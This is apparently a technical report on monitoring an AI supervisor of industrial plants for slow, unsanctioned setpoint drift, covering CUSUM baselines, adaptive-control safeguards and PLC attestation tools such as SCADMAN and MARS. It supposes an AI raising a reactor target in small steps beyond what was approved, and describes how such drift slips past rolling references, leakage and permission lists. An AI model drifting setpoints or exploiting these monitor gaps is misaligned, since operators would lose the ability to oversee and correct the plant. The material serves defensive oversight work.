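Public health agencies have long used short rolling references to detect disease outbreaks. One method in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) compares the current count with the previous seven days, as *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* explains. The usual argument for a short period is that it keeps seasonal changes from setting off alarms, as noted in *FluBreaks*, which applied these methods to Google searches about flu. *Applying cusum-based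 methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* includes a variant that leaves a two-day gap before the current day, so that the start of an outbreak doesn't immediately raise the reference. The third row of the table has the same gap. Two days matter in an outbreak because cases may multiply within days, but for a year-long drift the gap only increases the offset from 0.02 to 0.03 °C.

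Cooling water is warmer in August than in January, so a fixed reference that didn't account for the season would raise an alarm every summer. Engineers can correct for the weather without letting the reference adapt to the AI's behavior. One way is to use data from before the AI took over to fit a model that predicts the temperature from the weather, the load and the feed, and then keep that model fixed. The residual would stay small through a hot summer but grow if the controller started operating the plant differently. However, equipment ages, so engineers eventually have to refit the model. As with any new baseline, they then have to determine how much of the change since the last one was approved.

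Steps behave differently from a steady climb. In the earlier reactor example, the AI raised the target by 1 °C at a time. If the temperature followed within a day, even the seven-day reference would produce an alarm on the second day, ignoring noise. But after a week the reference would have reached 81 °C, leaving no offset. An engineer who found an authorised account and a plausible reason behind each of the four steps might close each alarm separately without adding up the increases. With steps of 0.2 °C, the total against the rolling reference would peak at about 0.23, far below the threshold, but against the fixed reference it would pass 1.0 on day 11.

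The reference can also come directly from the controller's own plans. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, design a controller and a detector together and test them on a simulated pair of water tanks. The controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead, and the detector later compares the measured levels with those plans and feeds the residuals into a CUSUM. This is a reasonable way to detect an intruder who falsifies a sensor reading or a command, because the tanks then depart from the plan. It would be a poor check on the controller itself, because if an AI supervisor planned 84 °C and the reactor reached 84 °C, the residual would be zero even if 84 °C was the wrong target.

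The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing has changed, whatever reference the detector uses. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that many common drift detectors miss some kinds of drift.

### When two causes produce the same data

Suppose the fixed reference works and the alarm goes off on day 40. As Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay note, an alarm on a CUSUM chart is a reason to look for a cause. This reactor has at least two possible causes. The AI may be raising the temperature to compensate for declining catalyst activity, as the engineers approved. Or it may be repeating an old response to poor feed that is no longer justified. Either could raise the temperature by 0.005 °C a day.

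If every possible record is equally probable under both explanations, then

P(record | sanctioned) = P(record | unsanctioned)

By Bayes' rule, an investigator's odds that the drift was unsanctioned, after seeing the record, are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. Because the ratio is 1, the record does not change the odds. Any test applied to it must raise alarms equally often for sanctioned and unsanctioned drift. A more sensitive test would catch more unsanctioned drift, but it would flag sanctioned drift at the same higher rate. This also applies to detectors that learn from plant data, however large the model.

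The formula for the delay leads to the same conclusion. When the task is to tell the two causes apart, D measures the distance between the data they produce. If they produce the same data, D is zero and no amount of waiting will distinguish them.

Whether the two explanations can be separated depends on what the plant records. If the historian stores only the temperature, separating them may be impossible. Adding a laboratory measurement of catalyst activity may distinguish them, because only one explanation has the activity falling as the temperature rises. Hinder and colleagues give a practical example from a water network, where they wanted to find leaks from pressure readings. Demand for water also changes the pressure, but it follows a weekly pattern. They built that pattern into the comparison and obtained a detector that responded mainly to the leak rather than to weekly changes in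 demand.

A historian audit that looks for targets left high after the feed recovers also needs a record of the feed. It doesn't work for every cause of a raised target, because a catalyst that has lost activity usually won't regain it by itself, so a permanent increase in the target may be legitimate.

It is harder to determine whether a change was authorised than what caused it. Two reactors can have identical feed, catalyst and temperatures, even though the temperature increase was approved at only one of them. No sensor could distinguish them, because approval is a decision made by the organisation. The information has to come from outside the process data, such as from a signed change record that gives the new value, the reason and an end date. The record has to be this specific because a blanket approval would match every change equally well.

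A log of which account wrote each value can show whether the AI or an operator made a change, but not whether an AI change was justified. To judge that, the investigator also needs evidence of what caused or authorized the change. This is harder when controllers retune themselves, because the engineers' approval includes continual change.

### How many alarms would be correct

Even when the data do differ, most alarms can be wrong if unsanctioned drift is rare. For example, a hypothetical plant, or group of plants, has 2,000 episodes of drift, of which 10 (one in 200) are unsanctioned. A test flags 90 percent of the unsanctioned episodes and 5 percent of the legitimate ones. Engineers would rarely get a test that good from temperature data alone.

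- Of the 10 unsanctioned episodes, the test flags 9.
- Of the 1,990 legitimate episodes, it flags about 100.
- Of the roughly 109 alarms, 9 are correct, or about 8 percent.

On average, an engineer would find one real case for every 12 alarms investigated. After ten harmless ones, the engineer might understandably stop looking carefully, because a change in feed or weather would usually be the right explanation.

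Better sensitivity barely helps, since catching all 10 unsanctioned episodes would raise the share of correct flags only to about 9 percent. Reducing the false positive rate from 5 to 0.5 percent would raise it to about 47 percent. If the two kinds of drift produced identical data, the test would flag both at the same rate, and the share of correct flags would be 0.5 percent, the same as picking episodes at random.

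Change records could reduce the false positives without a better statistical test. If specific, signed approvals accounted for 95 percent of the legitimate episodes that the test flags, and for none of the unsanctioned ones, engineers could set aside the alarms with matching approvals. That would leave about 5 false alarms and 9 correct ones, so almost two in three would be real. This result depends heavily on assuming that no unsanctioned change has a matching approval. If engineers had signed off each small step because the recent data looked good, as in the steam-temperature example, the filter would remove the correct alarms too.

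## What adaptive control theory says about controllers that retune themselves

Since the 1950s, engineers have built controllers that change their own parameters while they run. This field, adaptive control, is the longest-studied case of a controller that alters its own later behaviour. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace it to aircraft autopilots. Fast aircraft fly in such varied conditions that no fixed set of tuning values suits all of them. They cite a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

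An adaptive controller's parameters are a simple form of persistent state, since there are only a few of them and engineers chose the formula that changes them. Even so, researchers found that the parameters can drift far from their proper values while the plant seems to run well.

### The update law

Suppose a plant's output is y = θ*ᵀφ, where φ is a list of measured signals and θ* a list of constants that nobody knows. The controller keeps an estimate θ and predicts the output as θᵀφ. Its prediction error is

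e = (θ − θ*)ᵀφ

The gradient update law changes the estimate in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

dθ/dt = −γ e φ

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. Each parameter changes at a rate proportional to the error and to the signal it multiplies, so all of them stop changing when the error is zero.

An early version of this idea, the MIT rule, could make a control loop unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Later researchers derived update laws from Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that never increase while the controller adapts. For plants that meet certain assumptions, this method guarantees that the tracking error, the gap between the plant's output and the desired one, shrinks to zero, but it doesn't guarantee that θ reaches θ*.

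### How parameters drift while the output looks settled

A controller might estimate a vessel's heating demand as a × feed flow + b × heat loss. In scaled units, the true values are a = 2 and b = 3, and both signals stay at 1, so the demand is 5. Estimates of a = 12 and b = −7 also give 5, so both pairs fit the data equally well as long as the signals stay at 1. If the feed flow doubles, the true demand is 7, but the bad estimates give 17.

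To find the right pair, the controller needs signals that vary. Engineers call the condition persistent excitation. For some window length T and some δ > 0, at every time t,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ δI, taken from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. This means that every window contains enough variation to separate the effect of each parameter from the others. A plant that holds a steady setpoint provides little of it. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the resulting conflict, which Feldbaum named dual control in 1960: a controller has to disturb the plant to learn about it and keep it steady to control it well.

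Disturbances can then move the parameters along the line of equally good estimates. A small vibration in a sensor reading enters both e and φ, and the update law multiplies them. The product includes the square of the vibration, which has a positive average even for a sine wave, so small changes to the parameters accumulate in the same direction for as long as the vibration lasts.

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated an adaptive controller becoming unstable. The controller assumed a first-order plant, but the simulated plant, like all real plants, had dynamics that the design left out, in this case a fast, well-damped component. With a constant setpoint of 2.0 and a sinusoidal disturbance of amplitude 0.5, the output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation while one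 feedback gain kept growing until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance also eventually made the loop unstable.

Making the disturbance smaller only delayed the failure. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance would make the drift take four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use these algorithms only with "safety nets", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

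In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Åström accepted the simulations but disputed the explanation. A constant setpoint provides enough excitation to determine one parameter, and this controller was adjusting two. The two parameters could therefore end up anywhere on a curve, and disturbances would move them along it. He suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too low, either adding variation deliberately or switching adaptation off. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation could help but warned against treating it as a complete solution, because some of the inputs that destabilised their system counted as sufficiently exciting by the usual measure.

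*Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) also reports very good regulation from an unmodified adaptive controller under a persistent disturbance, while the controller's parameters grew without bound. According to *Disturbance instabilities in an adaptive system* (Riedle, Cyr and Kokotovic, 1984), the disturbance doesn't have to vary quickly, and infrequent but persistent switches in an otherwise constant disturbance can be enough.

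Good performance is weak evidence that a self-tuning controller has stayed the same. A CUSUM test on the tracking error might never raise an alarm while the controller's parameters drift, so engineers also need to log the parameters and compare them with approved values.

The drift may become visible only when operating conditions change. Tsakalis (1997) explains in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that the estimator can't detect drift in directions that the signals don't excite. When the signals change, the hidden mismatch appears as a burst of error, like the jump from 5 to 17 in the heating example. He proves that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause such bursts in a wide class of algorithms if nothing guarantees sufficient excitation.

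### Stopping small updates with a dead zone

*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the 1985 simulations as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. Researchers kept the algorithms but modified the update law, mainly in three ways.

A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is small enough to be noise. In the version given in *Adaptive Control* (2024), the controller multiplies each update by α, where

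α = 1 if |e| > Δ, and α = 0 if |e| ≤ Δ

The engineer chooses Δ from a firm upper bound on the disturbance. If the real disturbance exceeds that bound, drift can start again.

The drawback is that the controller also ignores small errors with a real cause. Suppose a parameter ought to move by 1.0, and each day the controller closes 10 percent of the remaining gap. If Δ corresponds to a gap of 0.2, the controller stops adjusting it after 16 days, at about 0.8. Tsakalis also found that when the plant itself changes over time, as a fouling heat exchanger does, a dead zone no longer limits the size of the bursts.

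### Keeping parameters inside an allowed set

Projection confines the parameters to a set that engineers chose in advance. The update law works normally inside the set. When a parameter reaches the boundary and the next update would take it outside, the controller removes the outward part of the update and keeps the rest. Praly (1984), in *Robust Model Reference Adaptive Controllers, Part I*, combined projection with signal scaling and proved that all signals stay bounded. *Robust adaptive droop control for DC microgrids* (2017) uses projection in a power controller to stop bounded disturbances from driving the controller's parameters towards infinity.

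*Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) also reports that projection prevented parameter drift in physical experiments. It says there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the upper bound, and suggests running several experiments without projection to see how far the parameters normally move. These runs should be short and closely watched, because if the parameters are already drifting, the engineer will include the drift in the allowed range.

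The size of the set matters because a parameter can still drift inside it. Tsakalis proved that the worst-case error grows in proportion to the size of the set, so a generous bound allows a large burst. A tight bound, however, blocks adaptation that the controller needs. For example, with a limit of 0.5, a disturbance that pushes a parameter by 0.01 a day moves it to the boundary on day 50, where it stays. But a parameter that needs to move by 1.0 gets only halfway. The equivalent for a setpoint is a cumulative change limit, which caps its total distance from the approved value.

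### Leakage towards a stored value

Leakage, also called σ-modification, continually pulls each parameter back. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) calls it the most popular modification. An early account is by Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign*, who added the term −σK to the update law for a feedback gain K. Their gain leaks towards zero. If engineers instead measure each parameter by its distance from an approved value θ₀, the same term pulls it towards θ₀:

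dθ/dt = −γ e φ − σ(θ − θ₀)

Leakage builds a golden baseline, θ₀, into the controller. It continually pulls the controller's parameters back toward θ₀, in proportion to their distance from it, whereas a monitor would only report the difference.

For example, let x be a parameter's distance from its baseline, and suppose a disturbance pushes it up by 0.01 a day for no good reason. Without leakage, x reaches 3.65 after a year and continues to grow. With leakage of 5 percent a day,

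x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.01 − 0.05·x(t)

and x settles where the push and the pull are equal, at 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

Now suppose the plant really has changed, and the parameter ought to move by 1.0. The controller again closes 10 percent of the remaining gap each day, but the leak pulls it back:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.10·(1.0 − x(t)) − 0.05·x(t)

This settles at 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. The controller never makes the last third of a justified change, however long the need lasts. Other leakage rates give other compromises:

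| Leakage per day | Final distance under the spurious push | Final distance when the real need is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit (3.65 after a year) | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

No leakage rate in the table both removes the drift and permits the full adaptation, because the leak depends only on how far the parameter is from the baseline, not on why it moved. The final distance doesn't show the reason either. With 5 percent leakage, a parameter that really needs to move by 0.3 settles 0.2 from the baseline, the same distance as one that has drifted.

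More varied signals would help more than a different leakage rate. If the signals varied enough for the controller to correct 10 percent of its parameter error each day, the spurious push would move the parameter only 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 from its proper value, even with no leakage. The controller could also follow the real change to within 0.1. But the operator would have to accept deliberate variation in a plant that is supposed to run steadily.

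Ioannou and Kokotovic acknowledge that when the controller's model of the plant is exact, leakage creates a tracking error that would otherwise disappear. They write that the size of σ "reflects our ignorance" of the dynamics missing from the model. Leakage also doesn't always restore stability. In one set of simulations, the error grew without bound at σ = 0, 0.02 and 0.06 but stayed bounded at 0.08. When they made the neglected dynamics slower, or started with a larger error, no positive value of σ kept the error bounded.

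Researchers have tried to reduce this drawback. In *A New Leakage Term in the Adaptive Law*, Blažič, Matko and Škrjanc let the strength of the leak depend on the signals and describe the result as less conservative than σ-modification. A newer method combines a dead zone with extra damping in the controller. The bookseller's marketing text for Woodslane's *Robust Adaptive Control* presents it as the solution to the 40-year-old problem of withstanding disturbances without losing long-run accuracy. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* (2023) does prove that, for the systems it covers, the plant's state and the adapted parameter remain bounded under every bounded disturbance.

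Leakage also requires someone to protect θ₀ from changes. If engineers reset it to the current value every 30 days, the 5 percent leak lets the parameter move about 0.16 in each period. After 12 resets, the parameter is about 1.9 from the original baseline, compared with 0.2 if θ₀ had stayed fixed.

### Which assumptions fail for a language-model supervisor

The proofs require engineers to know a good deal about the plant. In the standard setting that Annaswamy and Fradkov describe, engineers know the form of the equations but not some of the constants. When the controller can measure only the plant's output, the classic design also requires knowing the plant's order, its relative degree (roughly, how indirectly the input acts on the output) and the sign of its gain (whether more input raises or lowers the output). The 1985 simulations violated the assumption about relative degree, so the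 guarantee of stability no longer applied.

A PID loop retuned by an AI system is fairly close to the setting that adaptive control theory assumes. The loop has three tuning values, a known formula and often a usable model of the process, so engineers can apply projection or leakage directly to the tuning values.

The notes and prompts of a language-model supervisor are much further from meeting the theory's assumptions. No engineer wrote an equation for how a stored note changes the next setpoint, and even the sign of the effect is uncertain. A note that a valve sticks in cold weather could lead the model to raise a temperature target or lower it, depending on the rest of the prompt. Excitation is also a problem, because the data must vary in as many independent directions as there are parameters. The controller in the 1985 simulations had two parameters, and a constant setpoint did not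 provide enough variation even for those. A plant is unlikely to produce enough variation to test every sentence in a long memory file.

Leakage also needs a measure of distance, but moving a paragraph 5 percent of the way back to an approved version has no clear meaning. The nearest equivalent is an expiry date that deletes a note unless someone renews it. Expiry could stop old responses to poor feed from lasting for months, but it would also delete correct lessons. None of the proofs covers expiry dates.

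Annaswamy and Fradkov wrote in 2021 that proving the stability of controllers trained by reinforcement learning was difficult and that few researchers had attempted it. According to Anderson's review, a plant model learned from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a controller change that looks good in the model may destabilise the real plant. The same problem could affect an AI supervisor that relies on forecasts fitted to data from its own past control.

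Setpoints are still numbers, so a separate program could pull them back towards approved values whatever kind of AI chose them. But the calculation that limited drift to 0.2 assumed a constant push, and a supervisor can push harder. If the reactor's setpoint is 84 °C and the approved value is 80 °C, leakage of 5 percent a day lowers the setpoint by about 0.2 °C in the first day. A supervisor that treats 84 °C as normal could cancel the leak by raising the setpoint 1 °C roughly every five days. The leak would no longer limit the drift, but the supervisor would have to keep making increases, which an auditor could find in the change log.

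## What testbed experiments show about attesting code and setpoints

An auditor who searches a change log for an AI supervisor's repeated setpoint increases needs the log to be complete and to identify correctly who or what made each change. The controllers must also still be running the programs that engineers approved. Researchers have tried to verify both on testbeds, which are small working plants or simulated processes connected to working controllers. Nearly all of these experiments concern intruders and compromised software, so their detection rates don't apply directly to an AI system that has permission to change setpoints.

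### Hashing the control program

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An engineer can store the hash of an approved control program and compute the hash again a year later. If the two match, the program file is unchanged. This is an easy way to check a golden baseline, including one that regulation requires a utility to keep.

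A compromised controller could send back the hash of its original code. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (Chen, Poskitt and Sun, 2021) describes two established defences. With hardware attestation, a verifier sends the controller a new challenge each time, and the controller uses a trusted chip to sign the challenge together with a hash of its code. With software attestation, the controller computes a checksum over its memory and the verifier times the answer, because an altered controller would need longer to produce the correct one. Older PLCs often lack the chip, and manufacturers may refuse access to the firmware, the built-in software beneath the control program. Some recent firmware, such as that in the Siemens S7 series, can compute checksums of the control program.

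Even a reliable hash covers only part of what determines a controller's behaviour. Suppose a reactor's program contains the rule

if temperature < setpoint, open the steam valve

The setpoint is a variable in the PLC's memory, so changing it from 80 °C to 84 °C leaves the program file unchanged. *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Adepu, Brasser and colleagues, 2018) describes "data-only" attacks, which leave the code alone and change a value such as the threshold at which an action starts.

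Engineers could also hash the setpoints, but a hash would show only that something had changed. The hashes of 80.1 °C and 95 °C look equally different from the hash of 80 °C, so comparing the numbers directly is more useful.

The hash of a control program also leaves out the controller's environment, including the firmware, the sensors and any other applications on the same device. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) point out in *SRLR* that altered firmware can change a PLC's outputs without leaving a visible trace in the program. According to *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), most digital twins, which are simulated copies of a plant, also leave out what happens in the firmware because they treat the controller as a black box.

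Hashing suits an AI supervisor's weights, surrounding program and standing instructions, because these should stay fixed between approved releases. It is less useful for a file of operating notes that the AI is supposed to update, since every new note, good or bad, would change the hash.

### Simulating all the controllers together

Adepu and colleagues built a monitor called SCADMAN, which checks the plant's behaviour instead of its files. It merges the control programs of all the PLCs into one large program and runs it next to a simple physical model of the plant. In each control cycle, SCADMAN goes through four steps:

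1. It predicts the new sensor readings from the previous state. For a water tank, the prediction is: new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × F, where F converts a flow rate into a change of level.
2. It compares the predictions with the readings that the PLCs report.
3. If they agree, it runs the merged program on those readings to find out which commands the PLCs should have sent, and compares these with the actual commands.
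4. If the commands also agree, it takes the reported state as the starting point for the next cycle.

SCADMAN relies on the physical connections between controllers. If a compromised PLC opens a valve and reports it as closed, a sensor on another PLC still measures the extra water. SCADMAN therefore needs at least one connected PLC to report accurately. It can show that the reports conflict, but it can't identify the PLC at fault.

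Near a switching point, small errors in the physical model can make the expected command differ from the real one. For example, a pump might start because a tank has fallen below 500 mm while the model still puts the level at 501 mm. SCADMAN therefore runs the program three times, on the reading itself and on the reading plus and minus an error margin, and accepts any command that one of the runs produces.

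Adepu and colleagues tested SCADMAN on recordings that other researchers had made at the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, a scaled-down plant with six PLCs that purifies about five gallons of water a minute. SCADMAN detected all 36 attacks in the recordings. Without the error margins, its false positive rate was 0.36 percent, or about 1,800 false alarms in seven days if the rate is a share of the 496,800 data points. With the margins and a 5 mm tolerance for tank levels, it produced no false positives. SCADMAN processed the seven days of data in 51 hours, so it could keep up with a plant of this size.

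The fourth step updates the reference every cycle, so SCADMAN can miss slow drift. Suppose someone pushes a tank level 1 mm further from its proper course in every cycle. The measured difference is only 1 mm each time, well within the tolerance, and SCADMAN then adopts the shifted level as correct. After 100 cycles, the level is 100 mm off. Adepu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that the safety checks in the PLC programs would stop the plant from becoming unsafe. Those checks may keep a tank from overflowing, but they wouldn't help with a reactor that creeps from 80 °C to 84 °C while staying within its safety limits.

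They suggest comparing the plant with a prediction made several cycles earlier. Over ten cycles the push would total 10 mm, twice the tolerance. But prediction errors would also accumulate, so engineers might have to widen the tolerance.

SCADMAN would have a more basic problem with an AI supervisor, because a setpoint is an input to the control program. If the monitor receives the new target of 84 °C, it predicts that the PLC will open the steam valve further, and the PLC does so. If engineers fix the monitor's copy of the target at 80 °C, it will raise an alarm at every legitimate change. SCADMAN can therefore verify that the controllers follow their targets, but not whether the targets are right.

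### Predicting what a controller should do

Chen and colleagues also checked behaviour on SWaT, but without a model of the water. They trained neural networks to predict which commands each PLC should send for given inputs. To produce the training data, they translated the six control programs into Python, varied the inputs at random to find which ones affected the commands, and generated up to 90,000 examples for each PLC. They did this on offline copies, so they didn't have to disturb the plant. A separate device can compare the networks' predictions with the PLCs' actual commands and raise an alarm when they differ.

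The researchers tested the idea on 120 altered programs, 20 for each PLC, each with one random change. They kept only changes that affected the commands. For each altered program, they found 1,000 sets of inputs for which its commands differed from the original's. The networks detected the alteration in all 120,000 cases.

This perfect score is not very surprising, because the test included only inputs for which the altered programs sent different commands from the original. A network that predicts the original's commands almost perfectly will make predictions that don't match those commands. In a plant, an altered program might go unnoticed for months until such inputs occurred. The altered programs also ran only offline and never controlled the testbed.

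The false alarm test used about four hours of data from the real testbed. For five of the PLCs, the networks' false alarm rates ranged from zero to 0.4 percent. For the second PLC the rate was 23.9 percent, although its network had been 99.3 percent accurate on random inputs. The cause was a single combination of inputs, common in normal operation, that the network got wrong. After Chen and colleagues added 100 correctly labelled copies of that case to the training data, the rate fell to 0.01 percent. Accuracy on random inputs can therefore be a poor guide to how often a monitor will raise false alarms in a plant, because a plant spends most of its time in a few conditions.

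An attacker who knows the network's parameters could also try to mislead it by adding small errors to the sensor readings. Errors of up to 1 percent caused some wrong prediction in 9.4 percent of cases. But to hide an altered program, the attacker needs the network to make one particular wrong prediction, and this worked in only 0.18 percent of cases.

An AI supervisor that moved alarm limits would probably cause a mismatch in this design, because the networks learned the water levels at which the SWaT alarms go off and how the PLCs respond. If an AI raised one of those levels from 800 to 820 mm, the PLC's commands could differ from the prediction whenever the water was between the two. An approved change would cause the same mismatch, so engineers would have to retrain the network on the new limit. If they retrained it after every small change, the network would become another rolling reference.

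Later work has tried to make such models easier to understand. Zhou and colleagues' SRLR searches for a short formula that reproduces a controller's outputs from its inputs. An engineer can read the formula and see which relationship a suspicious command broke. The method uses only recorded data, which is practical because some operators they had worked with couldn't share their control code with outside security firms.

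One of their tests is directly relevant to AI systems that retune control loops. They simulated a power grid's frequency control and altered the tuning values of its PID controller. SRLR reached an F1 score of 0.996, compared with 0.974 for the next best method. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of affected readings that the method catches. But the changes were large. They were random, with a standard deviation of 1, while the formulas in the paper imply original tuning values of about 2.1, 0.6 and 1.2. A language model that adjusted a loop by 2 percent at a time would be much harder to detect, and Zhou and colleagues report slightly worse performance when the altered values were close to the originals.

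On the SWaT recordings, SRLR caught about 72 percent of the affected readings, with a false positive rate of 0.68 percent and an F1 score of 0.83. The F1 score is somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried every possible alarm threshold and reported the best result, which an operator can't do in advance. The method assumes that a short equation links the controller's inputs to its outputs. That is true of many PID loops but unlikely to be true of a language model choosing setpoints from a page of text.

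### Finding out which program wrote a value

SCADMAN and the methods that followed it can detect when a controller is behaving abnormally, but they don't identify who or what changed a variable. This has become harder to determine because many PLCs now run several applications alongside the main control program, for tasks such as diagnostics, logging and cloud connections. These applications can share variables with the control program, and PLCs generally don't record which application wrote a value.

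*MARS* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) addresses this gap. One of its examples is a model production line where a control program sorts workpieces according to a shared variable. An identification application has permission to set the variable, and a diagnostic application may only read it. If the diagnostic application is compromised and sets the variable to "discard", the control program discards a good workpiece. Checking the value would not reveal the violation, because "discard" is a valid value written by an application that lacked permission to set it.

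#### The list of permitted writers

For each monitored variable v, the plant operator supplies a list of the applications that may change it:

W_v = {a : application a may modify v}

Engineers can write the list of permissions from design documents and site policy, and MARS never adds to it automatically. If an unlisted application writes to a variable during testing, MARS reports a violation instead of learning the write as normal behaviour.

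Before deployment, MARS runs the control program and all the applications on a virtual PLC, a software version of the controller that engineers can instrument freely. The software there records each write as

e = ⟨a, v, x → x′, t⟩

where a is the application, v the variable, x and x′ the old and new values, and t the time. MARS then only has to look up whether a is in W_v.

#### The shadow controller

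A compromised application may misbehave only after it leaves testing and runs in the plant. For this case, MARS runs an instrumented "shadow" virtual PLC alongside the real one, with the same applications and relevant inputs. The real PLC needs no modification. It supplies a snapshot of the monitored variables after each control cycle, and comparing consecutive snapshots shows which values changed.

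The two controllers aren't perfectly synchronized, so MARS aligns them by control cycle instead of clock time. When a variable changes on the real PLC, MARS looks for the same change in the corresponding cycle on the shadow, then in the cycles just before and after it. If it finds exactly one match, MARS reads the application's name from the shadow's record and checks it against the list.

If there is no match, the change happened only on the real PLC. MARS then collects every application that ran on the shadow during those three cycles and treats them as candidates. What it reports depends on who they are:

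| Candidates | Report |
|---|---|
| One application | Names it and checks it against the list |
| Several, none of them permitted | A violation by an unidentified writer |
| Several, some of them permitted | Origin and authorisation both ambiguous |
| None | An unexplained change |

For example, suppose only the identification application may set the sorting variable. If the candidates are a diagnostic and a logging application, one of them must have broken the rule, even though MARS can't identify which.

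#### What the tests found

Abbas and Xu tested MARS on a model manufacturing line, a chemical process and a water-treatment system, each with a different make of PLC. They devised 15 attacks, five per testbed, in which an application without permission changed a variable to another legitimate value. The variables included setpoints, speeds, thresholds and operating modes.

MARS detected all 15 attacks before deployment. In the harder test, where the misbehaviour occurred only on the real PLC, each attack ran ten times with different timing. MARS reported a violation in all 150 runs, named the correct application in 140 of them, and never named the wrong one. In the other ten runs, several applications without permission had run at about the right time, so it was unclear which one had made the write.

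In normal operation, the monitor raised no false alerts in 59,810 variable updates. If the updates are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 20,000 at 95 percent confidence, so a large plant with a million updates a day could get up to about 50 false alerts a day. The median time from a change to a decision was 24.3 to 32.7 milliseconds, depending on the testbed. Even at this speed, the alert comes after the value has changed, so the control program may already have acted on it. Abbas and Xu would like future PLCs to check permissions themselves and reject unauthorized writes before the control program uses them.

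The same 15 attacks were also replayed against two other kinds of monitor. One that checks whether the process is in a plausible state detected four, and one that looks for a matching network command detected three. This comparison favours MARS because the attacks were chosen to use legitimate values, and the paper presents the three methods as complementary.

The attribution depends heavily on timing. The next table gives the results for the same 150 attack runs with other settings, and with random shifts in when the applications ran on the shadow.

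| Condition | Correct application named | Ambiguous | No candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cycle only | 98 | 9 | 43 |
| One cycle either side (standard) | 140 | 10 | 0 |
| Two cycles either side | 132 | 18 | 0 |
| Three cycles either side | 123 | 27 | 0 |
| Standard, with shifts of up to 2 cycles | 119 | 16 | 15 |
| Standard, with shifts of up to 5 cycles | 76 | 24 | 50 |

A window that is too narrow misses the application responsible for a change, and one that is too wide includes unrelated applications. The responsible application is also harder to identify on busy controllers. In a separate set of 200 runs, MARS identified it every time when one application was active near the attack, but only 70 percent of the time when four or five were.

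Abbas and Xu also tried simply suspecting whichever applications had written to the variable before. This identified the right one in only 4 of the 150 runs, so an investigator who assumes that the usual writer made a suspicious change could easily be wrong.

MARS has only circumstantial evidence of which application wrote a value. If only one application ran at the right time on the shadow, MARS identifies it as the writer, but nobody has observed the write itself on the real PLC. MARS can also miss a value that an application writes and then overwrites within one cycle. This matters little for slow drift, where the changed value stays in place for weeks.

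### When the AI is a permitted writer

MARS does not detect the misuse of a variable that an application already has permission to write, a case Abbas and Xu exclude from the start. An AI supervisor normally has this permission. In the reactor example, the supervisor couldn't do its job unless it was on the list for the temperature setpoint, so each step from 80 °C to 84 °C would pass the check.

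Network monitoring has a similar limitation. Das, Werth and Morris (2025) observe in *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* that commands from a compromised operator screen still look legitimate to monitors outside the control loop. Their detector runs inside the PLC and missed no attacks in tests on a model oil terminal. But it examines only network message headers, so it couldn't detect a drifting setpoint either.

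MARS would still help enforce the limits of the AI's job. An operator could put the supervisor on the list for writing the temperature setpoint but not on the lists for alarm limits and tuning values. If the supervisor began to widen an alarm band, MARS would report the first write. Repeating the write would not make it acceptable, because the list stays fixed.

Many AI supervisors run on a separate computer and send their setpoints to the PLC over the network. The shadow PLC would receive the same setpoints, and its record would probably name the communication application that passed them on. An operator's change could arrive through the same application. To tell the two apart, the plant needs to give the AI and the operators separate identities where they issue their commands.

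If the AI runs on the PLC, it could make unauthorized changes by other programs harder to detect. Suppose the AI is allowed to write dozens of variables and runs in nearly every cycle. When a compromised diagnostic application changes one of those variables, the possible sources of the change include both programs. Since the AI is allowed to write that variable, MARS can report only an ambiguous change, not a violation. None of the 150 test runs involved such a mix of possible sources, so the perfect detection rate doesn't cover this case. Keeping the AI's permissions narrow would reduce the problem.

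A plant can also drift when no code or setpoint changes, as when the supervisor left the target at 81 °C after the feed had recovered. MARS and similar tools respond to changes, so they would not detect this drift.

### A setpoint attestation record

For each write on its virtual PLC, MARS records the writer, the variable, the old value, the new value and the time. With an AI supervisor, the record also needs to include a reason for each change, an approval that covers it and a running total of how far the setpoint has moved. The record below is a made-up example that adds these three, and none of the experiments above tested it. A tag is the name under which a plant's software stores a variable.

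| Field | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | AI supervisor, own account | AI supervisor, own account |
| Tag | Reactor temperature setpoint | Reactor temperature setpoint |
| Old value | 80 °C | 81 °C |
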